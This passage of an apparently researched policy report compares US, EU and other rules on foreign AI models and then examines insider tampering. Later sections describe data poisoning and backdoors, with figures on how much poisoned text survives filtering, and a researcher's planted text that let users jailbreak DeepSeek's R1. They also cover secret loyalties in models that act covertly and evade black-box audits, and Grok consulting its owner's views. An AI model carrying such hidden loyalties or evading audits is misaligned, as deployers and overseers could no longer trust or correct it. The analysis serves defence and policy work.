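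3. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.
4. A supplier that objects can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, for a limited review.

The first public order under this law appeared in September 2025. The Director of National Intelligence barred products from Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from intelligence agencies and from contractors' systems that handle certain highly classified information. The National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025) notes that the order is indefinite and gives no reason for the exclusion. It had already taken effect in July, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

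The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing schemes for many agencies, then also removed Acronis from its online catalogue. Contractors covered by the order had to search their records for Acronis products and report any they found within three business days.

Switzerland is not on the Commerce Department's list of adversaries. Acronis's founder was born in the Soviet Union, so officials may have worried about Russian ties, or they may have found something wrong with the software. They stated no reason, so outsiders can only guess. A buyer learns from the order only that someone with access to secret information decided against Acronis.

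In 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, used another section of the 2018 law to designate Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic (2026) challenged the designation in the Washington appeals court, which declined in April to suspend it. The judges considered the company's likely losses mainly financial (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A federal judge in California, hearing a parallel case over related measures, called the government's record "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

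### Europe's high-risk suppliers

The European Union's 5G toolbox of January 2020 is a set of non-binding recommendations that leaves decisions about telecom suppliers to national governments. Each member state is meant to assess its suppliers' risk profiles, considering each supplier's ownership, its links to a foreign government, and that country's laws and democratic checks. The assessment also covers product quality and security practices, so a badly run company from a friendly country can score poorly too. The toolbox recommends that governments then keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network, such as the core that routes all traffic.

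This approach doesn't require proof of tampering either, but it excludes suppliers only where an attack would do the most damage. Member states applied it unevenly, and by June 2023 only ten had used their powers to restrict suppliers. The European Commission stated that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than their competitors. In 2024 Germany and its operators agreed to remove the two companies' components from 5G core networks by the end of 2026. Britain, which had left the EU and had its own centre for inspecting Huawei's code, ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from all parts of their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules that would extend to other critical sectors.

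### What carries over to model weights

The legal part of the American argument applies easily to AI models. Alibaba is subject to Chinese jurisdiction as Kaspersky is to Russian, and an appeals court has allowed the government to stop using a product without proof of harm. The technical part applies less well. Antivirus software, drones and connected cars stay in contact with their makers after the sale, as do hosted AI apps, but model weights on the user's own machine don't have to.

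| Source of risk | Earlier products | Weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The maker can change the product after the sale | The publisher can't change the user's copy |
| Network link | The product can send data to its maker | None needed, though an agent with internet access can open one |
| Access to the system | Antivirus software can reach every file | The user chooses which files and tools the model can reach |
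| Withheld support | Customers lose protection against new threats | The model keeps working as before |
| Flaws added before delivery | Reviewers with the source code can look for them | Nobody can read the weights line by line |

A government that controlled an antivirus company could wait for a crisis, choose its victims and then send them a malicious update. With open model weights, it would have to choose the malicious behavior and its trigger before release, often without knowing who would use the model or for what. It couldn't correct a mistake afterwards or delete the evidence from other people's disks. Weights are therefore harder to use as a weapon than antivirus software, though an attacker could still choose a predictable trigger, such as a date or the name of a defense contractor.

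Bans on weights are also harder to enforce. Antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, so Commerce could make Kaspersky's products useless by cutting them off. A ban on dealing with Alibaba would not affect copies of Qwen that people already have. The Bureau of Industry and Security was already worried about Kaspersky code that other companies sold under their own brands. Wording like "in whole or in part" could cover a model that someone had copied, renamed and trained further, but officials could apply that wording only if they knew which model had been copied. It took an outside developer to identify the model behind Cursor's Composer 2.

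The connected-vehicle rule's exemptions would not suit open model weights. The rule exempts open-source software, which makes sense for code that anyone can read but not for weights. It also exempts older software, on the assumption that most of the danger comes from what a foreign company might do to the software later. That is reasonable for a car that receives updates, but a hidden trigger stays in a model's weights even after the publisher stops maintaining them.

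## Current rules on foreign AI models and how they decide what is foreign

In December 2026 an American company could still download a Chinese model and build a product on it without permission. The federal rules in force cover government systems and contractors' government work, and the only Chinese developers they name are DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Officials and members of Congress have proposed much wider rules. Those would have to define a Chinese model, which is harder than defining a Chinese drone because anyone can retrain a published model, rename it and release it from another country.

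### The order against DeepSeek

Until 2026, American agencies mostly made their own decisions about DeepSeek. The Commerce Department banned it from government devices in 2025 and the Navy told its members not to use it, according to Farrell's *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026). On 24 July 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, ordered all federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. DHS did not publish the order in the Federal Register until 20 October. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives 24 July as the release date printed on the order, and Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian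 IT Systems* (2026) also places it in July.

Mullin issued the order after the council of agencies had reviewed DeepSeek and recommended it. The legal basis was the 2018 supply-chain law that the Director of National Intelligence had used against Acronis. Unlike the Acronis order, this one includes reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives cyber and intelligence agencies extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and officials who type in prompts may be sending sensitive data to China. Outside researchers had also found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. The order includes only one short warning about the weights themselves, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

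Almost all of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own app, and few apply to weights run on an agency's own computer. Johnson adds that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. The legal duty to help Chinese intelligence doesn't explain why the order covers only DeepSeek, since Alibaba and Moonshot have the same duty. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, and the order doesn't prevent this.

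The order covers the products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, as well as "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations," a phrase it does not define. An implementation could be a running copy of a DeepSeek model, in which case the phrase covers a chatbot that sends its questions to one. It could also mean any use of DeepSeek during development, and an agency might then have to remove a payroll program because its programmers had asked DeepSeek for help with the code.

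The order doesn't apply to national security systems or to systems that hold compartmented intelligence. It affects contractors because a standard clause in federal contracts bars them from supplying excluded products or using them to perform the contract, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains.

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can request an exception in writing within 60 days after the order is issued. It must give a "compelling justification," such as the effect on a mission-critical function, and describe any other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, then approves or rejects the request. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count them. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a supplier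 that first read it in October may have been too late to ask a customer to seek an exception.

### Defence and intelligence systems

The military's rule is older. Congress passed it in December 2025 as Section 1532 of the defence law for fiscal year 2026, and it creates two categories. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the text under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

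"Covered artificial intelligence" means AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, or AI from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High-Flyer holds at least a 20% stake. The Defense Department had 30 days to remove covered AI from its systems, and contractors may not use it to perform a defence contract.

A "covered artificial intelligence company" is any AI provider that meets at least one of these conditions:

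- The provider is on one of two government lists, the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- It is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is under "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence by one of those countries, as the defense secretary determines.

This category includes Alibaba, Moonshot and nearly every other Chinese publisher. But the secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance against their models, and contractors have to avoid those models only if the secretary issues it. The mandatory ban covers only DeepSeek and High-Flyer's corporate family. Some summaries leave out this distinction. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, describes section 1532 as a ban on covered AI systems from all four countries, and the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) merges the two categories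 into one definition of prohibited AI.

The secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case for research, national-security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or mission-critical work. The testing waiver is useful because it lets the Pentagon run DeepSeek's models to examine them for hidden behavior. Section 6604 of the same law directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. Congress may add to these rules, since drafts of the 2027 defence law include provisions on AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

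### Proposals that are not yet rules

The No Adversarial AI Act would target countries instead of a single company. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, announced it in June 2025 with members of the House select committee on China. According to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the council behind the DeepSeek order would publish and update a list of AI that foreign adversaries produce or develop. Federal agencies could use listed AI only for purposes such as research, testing and mission-critical work, and would first have to notify the White House budget office and Congress in writing. In November 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees were still recommending a ban on Chinese models in government systems, which suggests the bill had not become law.

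A narrower Senate bill would prohibit executive agencies from using the "DeepSeek application" or any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company it owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill probably wouldn't apply to an agency that ran DeepSeek's weights itself.

None of these measures would affect a private company with no government business, but the Trump administration has considered several that would. In July 2026 Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported, from anonymous sources, on four ideas that officials had discussed the year before:

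1. The Commerce Department would put several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office would publish an advisory on threats from the labs, to discourage American companies from using their models.
3. The president would order that American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
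4. Commerce would use its powers over domestic supply chains to write rules against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared holding back innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials have since left. Axios reported that a ban was gaining support again after Moonshot released a new version of Kimi. David Sacks, an outside adviser, objected that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

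The four ideas would affect locally run weights differently. A liability rule for hosts would apply to cloud companies but perhaps not to a bank that runs Qwen in its own data centre. The Entity List mainly restricts what companies may export to a listed firm, and downloading a file the firm has already published is not an export to it. One of Axios's sources expected Entity List designations to cut off American access, but Americans have kept downloading weights from Zhipu, the company behind the Z.ai models, since Commerce listed it in January 2025.

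In November 2026 the administration was considering a milder step, making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using the models, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

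Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would affect, replied that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that approved American providers host the few Chinese ones. Moolenaar, one of the two House chairmen, welcomed the plan and said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Airbnb's customers would not learn from a disclosure rule whether anyone had tampered with Qwen. The rule could help with products like Cursor's Composer 2, whose Chinese base model was not disclosed at first, but only if companies also had to disclose which models their suppliers had built on.

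### Other governments' rules

In February 2025, Virginia's governor barred state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on government devices, contractors from doing so on state equipment, and anyone from doing so over state-run wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would add other Chinese models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*, the studies behind Virginia's decision found that DeepSeek sent data unencrypted, was easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training) and failed to block harmful prompts. The encryption problem is specific to the app, but the other two also affect users who run the weights locally.

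The same month, Australia's Home Affairs Department told government bodies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices. The minister, Tony Burke, called the approach country-agnostic, although the direction named a single Chinese company.

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order protects the public rather than only officials, but it does not affect people who run the weights at home.

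In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interface, but exempted the open models when users run them locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. Some private institutions take a similar approach. For example, the University of Notre Dame's *DeepSeek Explained* rules out services that DeepSeek controls but describes safer ways to try the same models.

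| Rule | DeepSeek's own app or website | The same model on another company's servers | Weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian order | Covered | Probably covered, as a third-party product | Apparently covered, as a DeepSeek product |
| US defence law, section 1532 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Virginia | Covered on state devices and networks | Probably covered there | Probably covered there |
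| Australia | Covered on government systems | Unclear | Probably covered, as a "product" |
| Czech Republic | Covered | Unclear | Exempt without contact with DeepSeek |
| Italy | Covered for all users | Not covered | Not covered |

The Czech exemption makes sense for protecting data, but it doesn't protect against a hidden trigger. The American rules keep any hidden trigger in a DeepSeek model out of government systems, though the reasons for those rules are mostly unrelated to triggers.

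### China's objection and its own limits

China's foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade. The Chinese embassy made a similar complaint about the disclosure idea, adding that such steps "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests."

China also limits foreign AI. Under measures in force since August 2023, anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own terms also exclude China, so Chinese rules aren't the only reason their chatbots are unavailable there. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said Apple had chosen his company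 to supply AI features for iPhones in China.

China's 2023 measures cover services and don't restrict models by nationality. They also exempt organisations that use AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese bank could run Meta's Llama on its own servers to sort documents. But in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers who build public services on somebody else's base model to use one registered with the authorities. This effectively excluded Llama from public chatbots, even if it ran on Chinese computers. China's rules therefore limit private companies, which the American rules mostly don't, but they restrict internal use much less than the American rules do for government agencies.

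### What makes a model Chinese

Most people would call Qwen Chinese because Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Section 1532 refers to where a company is "domiciled" but does not define the word. Lawyers often treat a company's place of registration as its domicile, and Alibaba registered its parent company in the Cayman Islands. A sensible official would still call Alibaba Chinese, since its managers and most of its engineers work in China, where the state can give them orders. For someone worried about hidden behavior, where those people work matters more than where the company is registered.

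The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies can include only those that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, according to the June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). The list might therefore leave out a military-linked publisher that only posts free weights from China, though the domicile test would still cover it.

Ownership can also be misleading. Before Alibaba sold shares in New York in 2014, Japan's SoftBank and America's Yahoo together owned more than half of it, but it was still under Chinese jurisdiction. An ownership test is more useful for identifying a company outside China that Chinese investors could influence. Section 1532 uses a 20% threshold for High-Flyer's holdings. The 2024 law aimed at TikTok uses the same figure but adds up the stakes of all owners based in adversary countries, so three Chinese investors with 7% each would meet the threshold.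 A 20% stake doesn't necessarily give an investor access to the training data, which an engineer may be able to change without owning any shares.

The place of training is no easier to use to determine a model's origin. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia's chips. Under a rule based on where the computers are, those models would count as Southeast Asian, even though engineers at Chinese companies chose the data.

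American products built on Chinese weights are harder to classify. Anysphere, which makes Cursor and Composer 2, is American, and so is SpaceX, which bought it. Composer 2 is therefore American by headquarters and ownership, but it began as a version of Kimi, a Chinese model, and could have inherited a flaw from it. A rule based only on the seller's nationality would not account for that risk, but a rule based on where the weights came from requires a definition of when their origin no longer matters. A developer might retrain a Chinese model for a day or for months, or average its weights with those of another version, and there is no obvious point at which the result becomes American.

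Section 1532 covers a company that "is domiciled" in China, so the domicile test would no longer apply to a publisher that trained a model in Beijing and then moved to Singapore, even though the weights had not changed. The foreign control test might still apply, but only if the defense secretary found such control. Moving did not end Beijing's interest in Manus, a company that makes AI agents and relocated from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

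Distillation further complicates the question of a model's ancestry. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from leading American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory doesn't prohibit anything, and the DeepSeek order does not cite it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions were possible, but by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

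DeepSeek's older model licence, reproduced in the software licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, counts models made by distillation as derivatives, including those trained on synthetic data from DeepSeek's model. If the agencies are right that DeepSeek trained its models on answers from American ones, the same reasoning would make its models derivatives of those American models. That would not make DeepSeek's models safer, because DeepSeek would still have chosen which answers to train on and could have added its own examples.

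American developers have also learned from Chinese models. Nvidia, whose Nemotron family is one of the main American alternatives to Qwen, trained its 2025 Llama Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

### One derivative under two American rules

In February 2025 Perplexity, a San Francisco company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a derivative of R1. Perplexity had trained R1 further to answer questions that it avoided because of Chinese censorship. Suppose a contractor wants to run R1 1776 on an isolated server for two jobs, one for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Agriculture.

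For the Pentagon job, the contractor has to work through section 1532:

1. Who developed the model? DeepSeek did most of the training and Perplexity did a much smaller part at the end. If R1 1776 is simply R1 with changes, DeepSeek developed it and the ban applies. If it is a new model, Perplexity developed it.
2. Is it a "successor"? The ban includes successor AI "developed by" DeepSeek. That wording suggests that DeepSeek must have made the successor too, as it did with its later V4 model. Freshfields expects complex questions about how far the word extends.
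3. Did High-Flyer "support" Perplexity? Someone could argue that giving R1 away was a kind of support. But that would make everyone who builds on a free DeepSeek model a supported entity, so a court would probably look for money or a closer relationship.
4. Does the wider category matter? Perplexity is in California and is not a covered company on that basis. DeepSeek is one, but this matters only if the secretary has issued guidance, and the contractor would still have to decide who developed R1 1776.

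The result depends almost entirely on the word "developed," which section 1532 does not define.

The Agriculture job is simpler because the DHS order applies. R1 1776 is a third-party product that Perplexity made by training a DeepSeek model, so the order covers it unless "implementations" has some very narrow meaning. The contractor might therefore be free to use the model for the military but not for a farm programme, although an attacker would have more to gain from the military job.

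Other models produce further mismatches:

| Model | Section 1532 ban | DHS order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, run offline | Covered | Covered |
| A version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | Covered if the last company to train it counts as the developer | Covered, as a DeepSeek product |
| Nvidia's Llama Nemotron, trained partly on R1's answers | Probably not covered | Covered on a broad reading of "developed using" |
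| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi | Not covered without wider guidance | Not covered |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Not covered without wider guidance | Not covered |

These uncertainties create legal risk for contractors, who Freshfields expects will have to certify compliance with the defence rules. A false certificate can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. Cautious companies may avoid any model derived from DeepSeek, whatever the rules turn out to mean, while continuing to use Qwen.

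## How insiders and owners can change a model inside any developer

Critics of country-of-origin rules dispute the rules' assumption that a foreign publisher is more dangerous than a domestic one. They argue that implanting behavior in a model requires access to it during development, and that some employees, managers and owners have this access at every developer in every country. A buyer who replaces Alibaba's Qwen with an American model still has to trust the people who have this access at the American developer.

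Public cases support part of this objection. xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, blamed employees for two changes to its Grok chatbot in 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for disrupting a training project. But there is no evidence that any of these people put a hidden behavior into published weights. Even if insiders could do this at any developer, it may be much more likely at some than at others.

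### Who can change a model at each stage

A developer first trains a model on a very large collection of text (pre-training). It then uses smaller sets of sample answers and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions (post-training). If the developer also runs a hosted app, its staff write a system prompt, instructions that the software places before every conversation.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends many of the checks in the table below. It considers the whole field underdeveloped, so the table shows what a careful developer might do and doesn't describe any particular company.

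| Stage | Who can usually change it | Possible internal checks | Does a change affect the published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Data engineers, and outsiders who post text online | Filters, records of where text came from, regular hashing of stored data | Yes |
| Post-training examples and ratings | Researchers, contractors who write or rate answers, sometimes users who rate them | Approval by a second person, a log of every change | Yes |
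| Training code | Engineers and researchers | Code review, logs that nobody can edit | Yes |
| Final weights | The few people who can write to the storage | Signed snapshots, approval by several people before release | Yes |
| System prompt | Staff who run the app | Code review, publishing the prompt | No |

Outsiders can reach only some of these stages, and they have little control over the result. Someone who posts poisoned text online can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that it will get past the filters. But in 2025 an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety training. Banerjee and Aarne count this as a successful backdoor.

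An insider who works on post-training has much more control. This person may know how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly because they mostly expect attacks from the public web.

Even a very good filter may not stop an attacker from planting a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne start from the experiments in which 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens in total, were enough to plant one. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, to get the same amount through. That is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. They also assume that the filter never discards good text by mistake, which real filters do.

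Hashes can expose a swap of the final weights, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A developer could save the weights, data and settings at every step for a later audit, but this would require an enormous amount of storage.

Other checks take time or create new risks. For example, a developer can split the filtering work among several teams so that no single employee can design data to pass every filter. This slows everyone down and gives more power to the few people who still understand the whole system.

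Some developers have said how far their protection against insiders goes. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised controls against weight theft that covered "basic insider risk" but not sophisticated insiders. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic now has a more ambitious plan to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for insider threats.

### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

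In early 2025, Grok's answers listed Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network. When the answers suddenly became milder, users found new instructions in Grok's system prompt that protected the two men. xAI admitted the change and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

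The second change came on 14 May 2025, when Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. Users on X noticed quickly, a *New York Times* reporter documented the pattern the same day, and other news outlets reproduced it.

xAI announced two days later that "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt had made Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic," as quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An employee had made the change at about 3:15 in the morning, and it had skipped the normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. xAI did not name the employee. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts,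 tighten its reviews and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

Neither change would have affected someone who downloaded Grok's weights, because the operator of a hosted app supplies the system prompt separately from the weights. People who run a model locally write their own prompt or use none. A publisher can include default instructions in the files that accompany the weights, and Pillar Security found in 2025 that an attacker can hide malicious instructions there. But these instructions are ordinary text, so a careful user can read and delete them.

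There is weak evidence that xAI also changed Grok's weights. Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder after xAI removed the instructions protecting them. In tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its old criticism, even though xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have trained the model further or otherwise adjusted its output. Further training would have made the answers of a downloaded copy milder too. But Grok also searches the web, so its answers could have changed because the search results did.

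These incidents became known because huge numbers of people saw the strange answers. If an employee changed a model to give insecure code to just one defense contractor, the public would not see it.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The app displayed the model's reasoning and searches, and showed that it looked for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel."

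Willison, a software developer, got Grok to show him its system prompt. He found no instruction to consult Musk, but the prompt did say that xAI had built the model. He guessed that Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because Musk owns xAI, and he thought this was probably unintended. The behavior was also inconsistent. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine." When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of arguments on both sides.

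xAI's explanation on 15 July was similar. When users asked for Grok's opinion, the company said, the model searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order "to align itself with the company." xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it also noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

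That note suggests the habit came at least partly from the weights, so some of it could have carried over to a downloaded copy. A user who ran the weights without a search tool wouldn't see searches for Musk's posts, but the model might still lean towards what it had learned about its maker's views. xAI did not say that any employee had trained this in on purpose, and a training process can produce favouritism towards an owner even if nobody orders it.

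### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but said nothing publicly until October, when rumours about the damage were spreading on Chinese social media. In a statement that Futurism quotes in translation, it said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. Chen of the *South China Morning Post* writes that the intern belonged to a team that develops advertising technology. ByteDance reported the matter to the intern's university and industry associations. It denied that the interference had affected its commercial products or large language models, and called some online claims exaggerated.

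That November ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he had manipulated code and made unauthorised modifications, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The article describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier assurance. No ruling appears to be public, so these remain accusations.

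ByteDance accused the intern of disrupting training, not of planting a secret behavior. A model published after such an attack would have the damage in its weights, but it would probably perform poorly, and ordinary tests would show it. The case matters for the objection because, if the accusation is true, even an intern had enough access to interfere with training.

A different kind of insider case, at OpenAI in October 2026, involved an alleged attempt to make secret recordings. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said it showed the need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case concerned the theft of information, not the alteration of a model, though inside information would help someone planning to alter one.

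### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an implanted tendency to advance the interests of an undisclosed person, company or state. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues call the beneficiary the principal, who might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. A loyalty is secret if users, auditors and the organisations that deploy the model don't know about it. If a company's published guidelines say that its model will favour its own products, the loyalty isn't secret, and customers can object or go elsewhere.

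Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions. The first is how broadly the loyalty activates, from a single password to every conversation. The other is how freely the model acts once it does, from one fixed response to whatever would help the principal most. Suppose someone makes a model loyal to a shipping company:

| | One fixed action | Free choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates only on a trigger** | When a rival's name appears, the model leaves one security check out of its code | When a rival's name appears, the model harms the rival in whatever way the task allows |
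| **Always active** | The model recommends the company to everyone who asks about shipping | The model looks for ways to help the company in every task, and waits if someone might notice |

The top left cell is an ordinary backdoor, like the one in the payments firm story. The bottom right cell is much harder to defend against because the model has no fixed trigger for a tester to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model works out what to do in each situation. Instilling such a goal probably takes more training data than planting a simple backdoor, so reviewers would have more chances to notice it.

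Researchers have already built models with narrow secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes Qwen models whose loyalties auditors failed to find by questioning the models. It is still unclear whether anyone can build a reliable version of the broadest kind of secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the abilities needed for it but might gain them soon.

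Kwon and colleagues want developers to secure the training process with access controls that apply to executives as well as staff. They also recommend testing models for loyalty to particular principals. This is more practical than looking for an unknown trigger, since testers can list the people and states most likely to want a loyal model. Banerjee puts the list at about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every technical insider at the leading companies. Each name requires many tests, though, because testers must distinguish real loyalty from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

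They advise governments to buy models from several companies and to get testing tools from someone other than the developer of the model being tested, because an insider could tamper with the tools too. In one experiment they cite, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a filter meant to block harmful requests.

Someone who downloads open weights can't impose access controls on the publisher, but can test the model and compare its answers with those of an independent model from another developer. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, would be a poor check on Moonshot's Kimi because it began as a version of Kimi.

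### When an attacker would wait

In separate essays, Banerjee argues that an attacker who wants a broad, lasting loyalty has reason to hold off:

1. Every attempt to plant a loyalty risks exposure.
2. A model that can't do much for its principal offers little reward for that risk.
3. Developers soon replace their models. Unless the loyal model can influence its successor, the attacker has to start again and take the same risk.
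4. The attacker should therefore wait until models can do AI research by themselves, and use a loyal model to pass the loyalty to later ones.

He adds that a patient attacker would prefer to act late in training, because further training might erase the loyalty. A developer may keep training a hosted model long after release, but the publisher's training of an open-weight model stops at release, so a loyalty planted just before then would stay in every unmodified copy.

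This reasoning gives users of today's models only limited comfort. It doesn't apply to narrow backdoors. Someone who wants insecure code in a payment system benefits as soon as the contractor uses the model, whether or not it influences any successor. The wait might be short even for the most ambitious loyalties, since the leading companies are all trying to automate AI research. Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years.

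### Rogue employees and owners

An employee acting alone has to get past the company's checks, and a log might later show who made the change. The company would then have every reason to dismiss the employee and call the police, but prosecution isn't certain. American law on economic espionage applies if a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that settles whether the main computer-crime statute covers employees who misuse legitimate access.

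An owner or chief executive is in a much stronger position because they can often override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen as a precedent for abuse at the top of a company. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, much as a model with a hidden trigger can behave well when tested. Volkswagen's own controls didn't stop this, and it came out after outside researchers measured exhaust on the road.

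Owners also have far more to lose than an employee with a grudge, because a proven backdoor could destroy the company's value. An executive usually needs engineers to insert one, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

That last protection may weaken. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes leaders of AI projects as the most dangerous source of secret loyalties, above government officials and foreign adversaries, particularly where AI systems have replaced the staff. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next model loyal without any other person knowing.

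Employees also need to know what is going on and be able to object safely. Anthropic gives the full version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to all full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so more people inside could notice if managers ignored it. Former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His lawsuit alleges neglect of safety, not tampering, but if his account is true, it shows how easily a company can remove an employee who raises concerns.

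Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an employee acted alone or followed orders. xAI blamed employees for both changes to Grok's prompt, one that shielded Musk from criticism and another that promoted a claim he had often repeated. This doesn't prove that he ordered either change, but xAI investigated itself and published few details, so the public can't check its account.

### How likely tampering is in different countries

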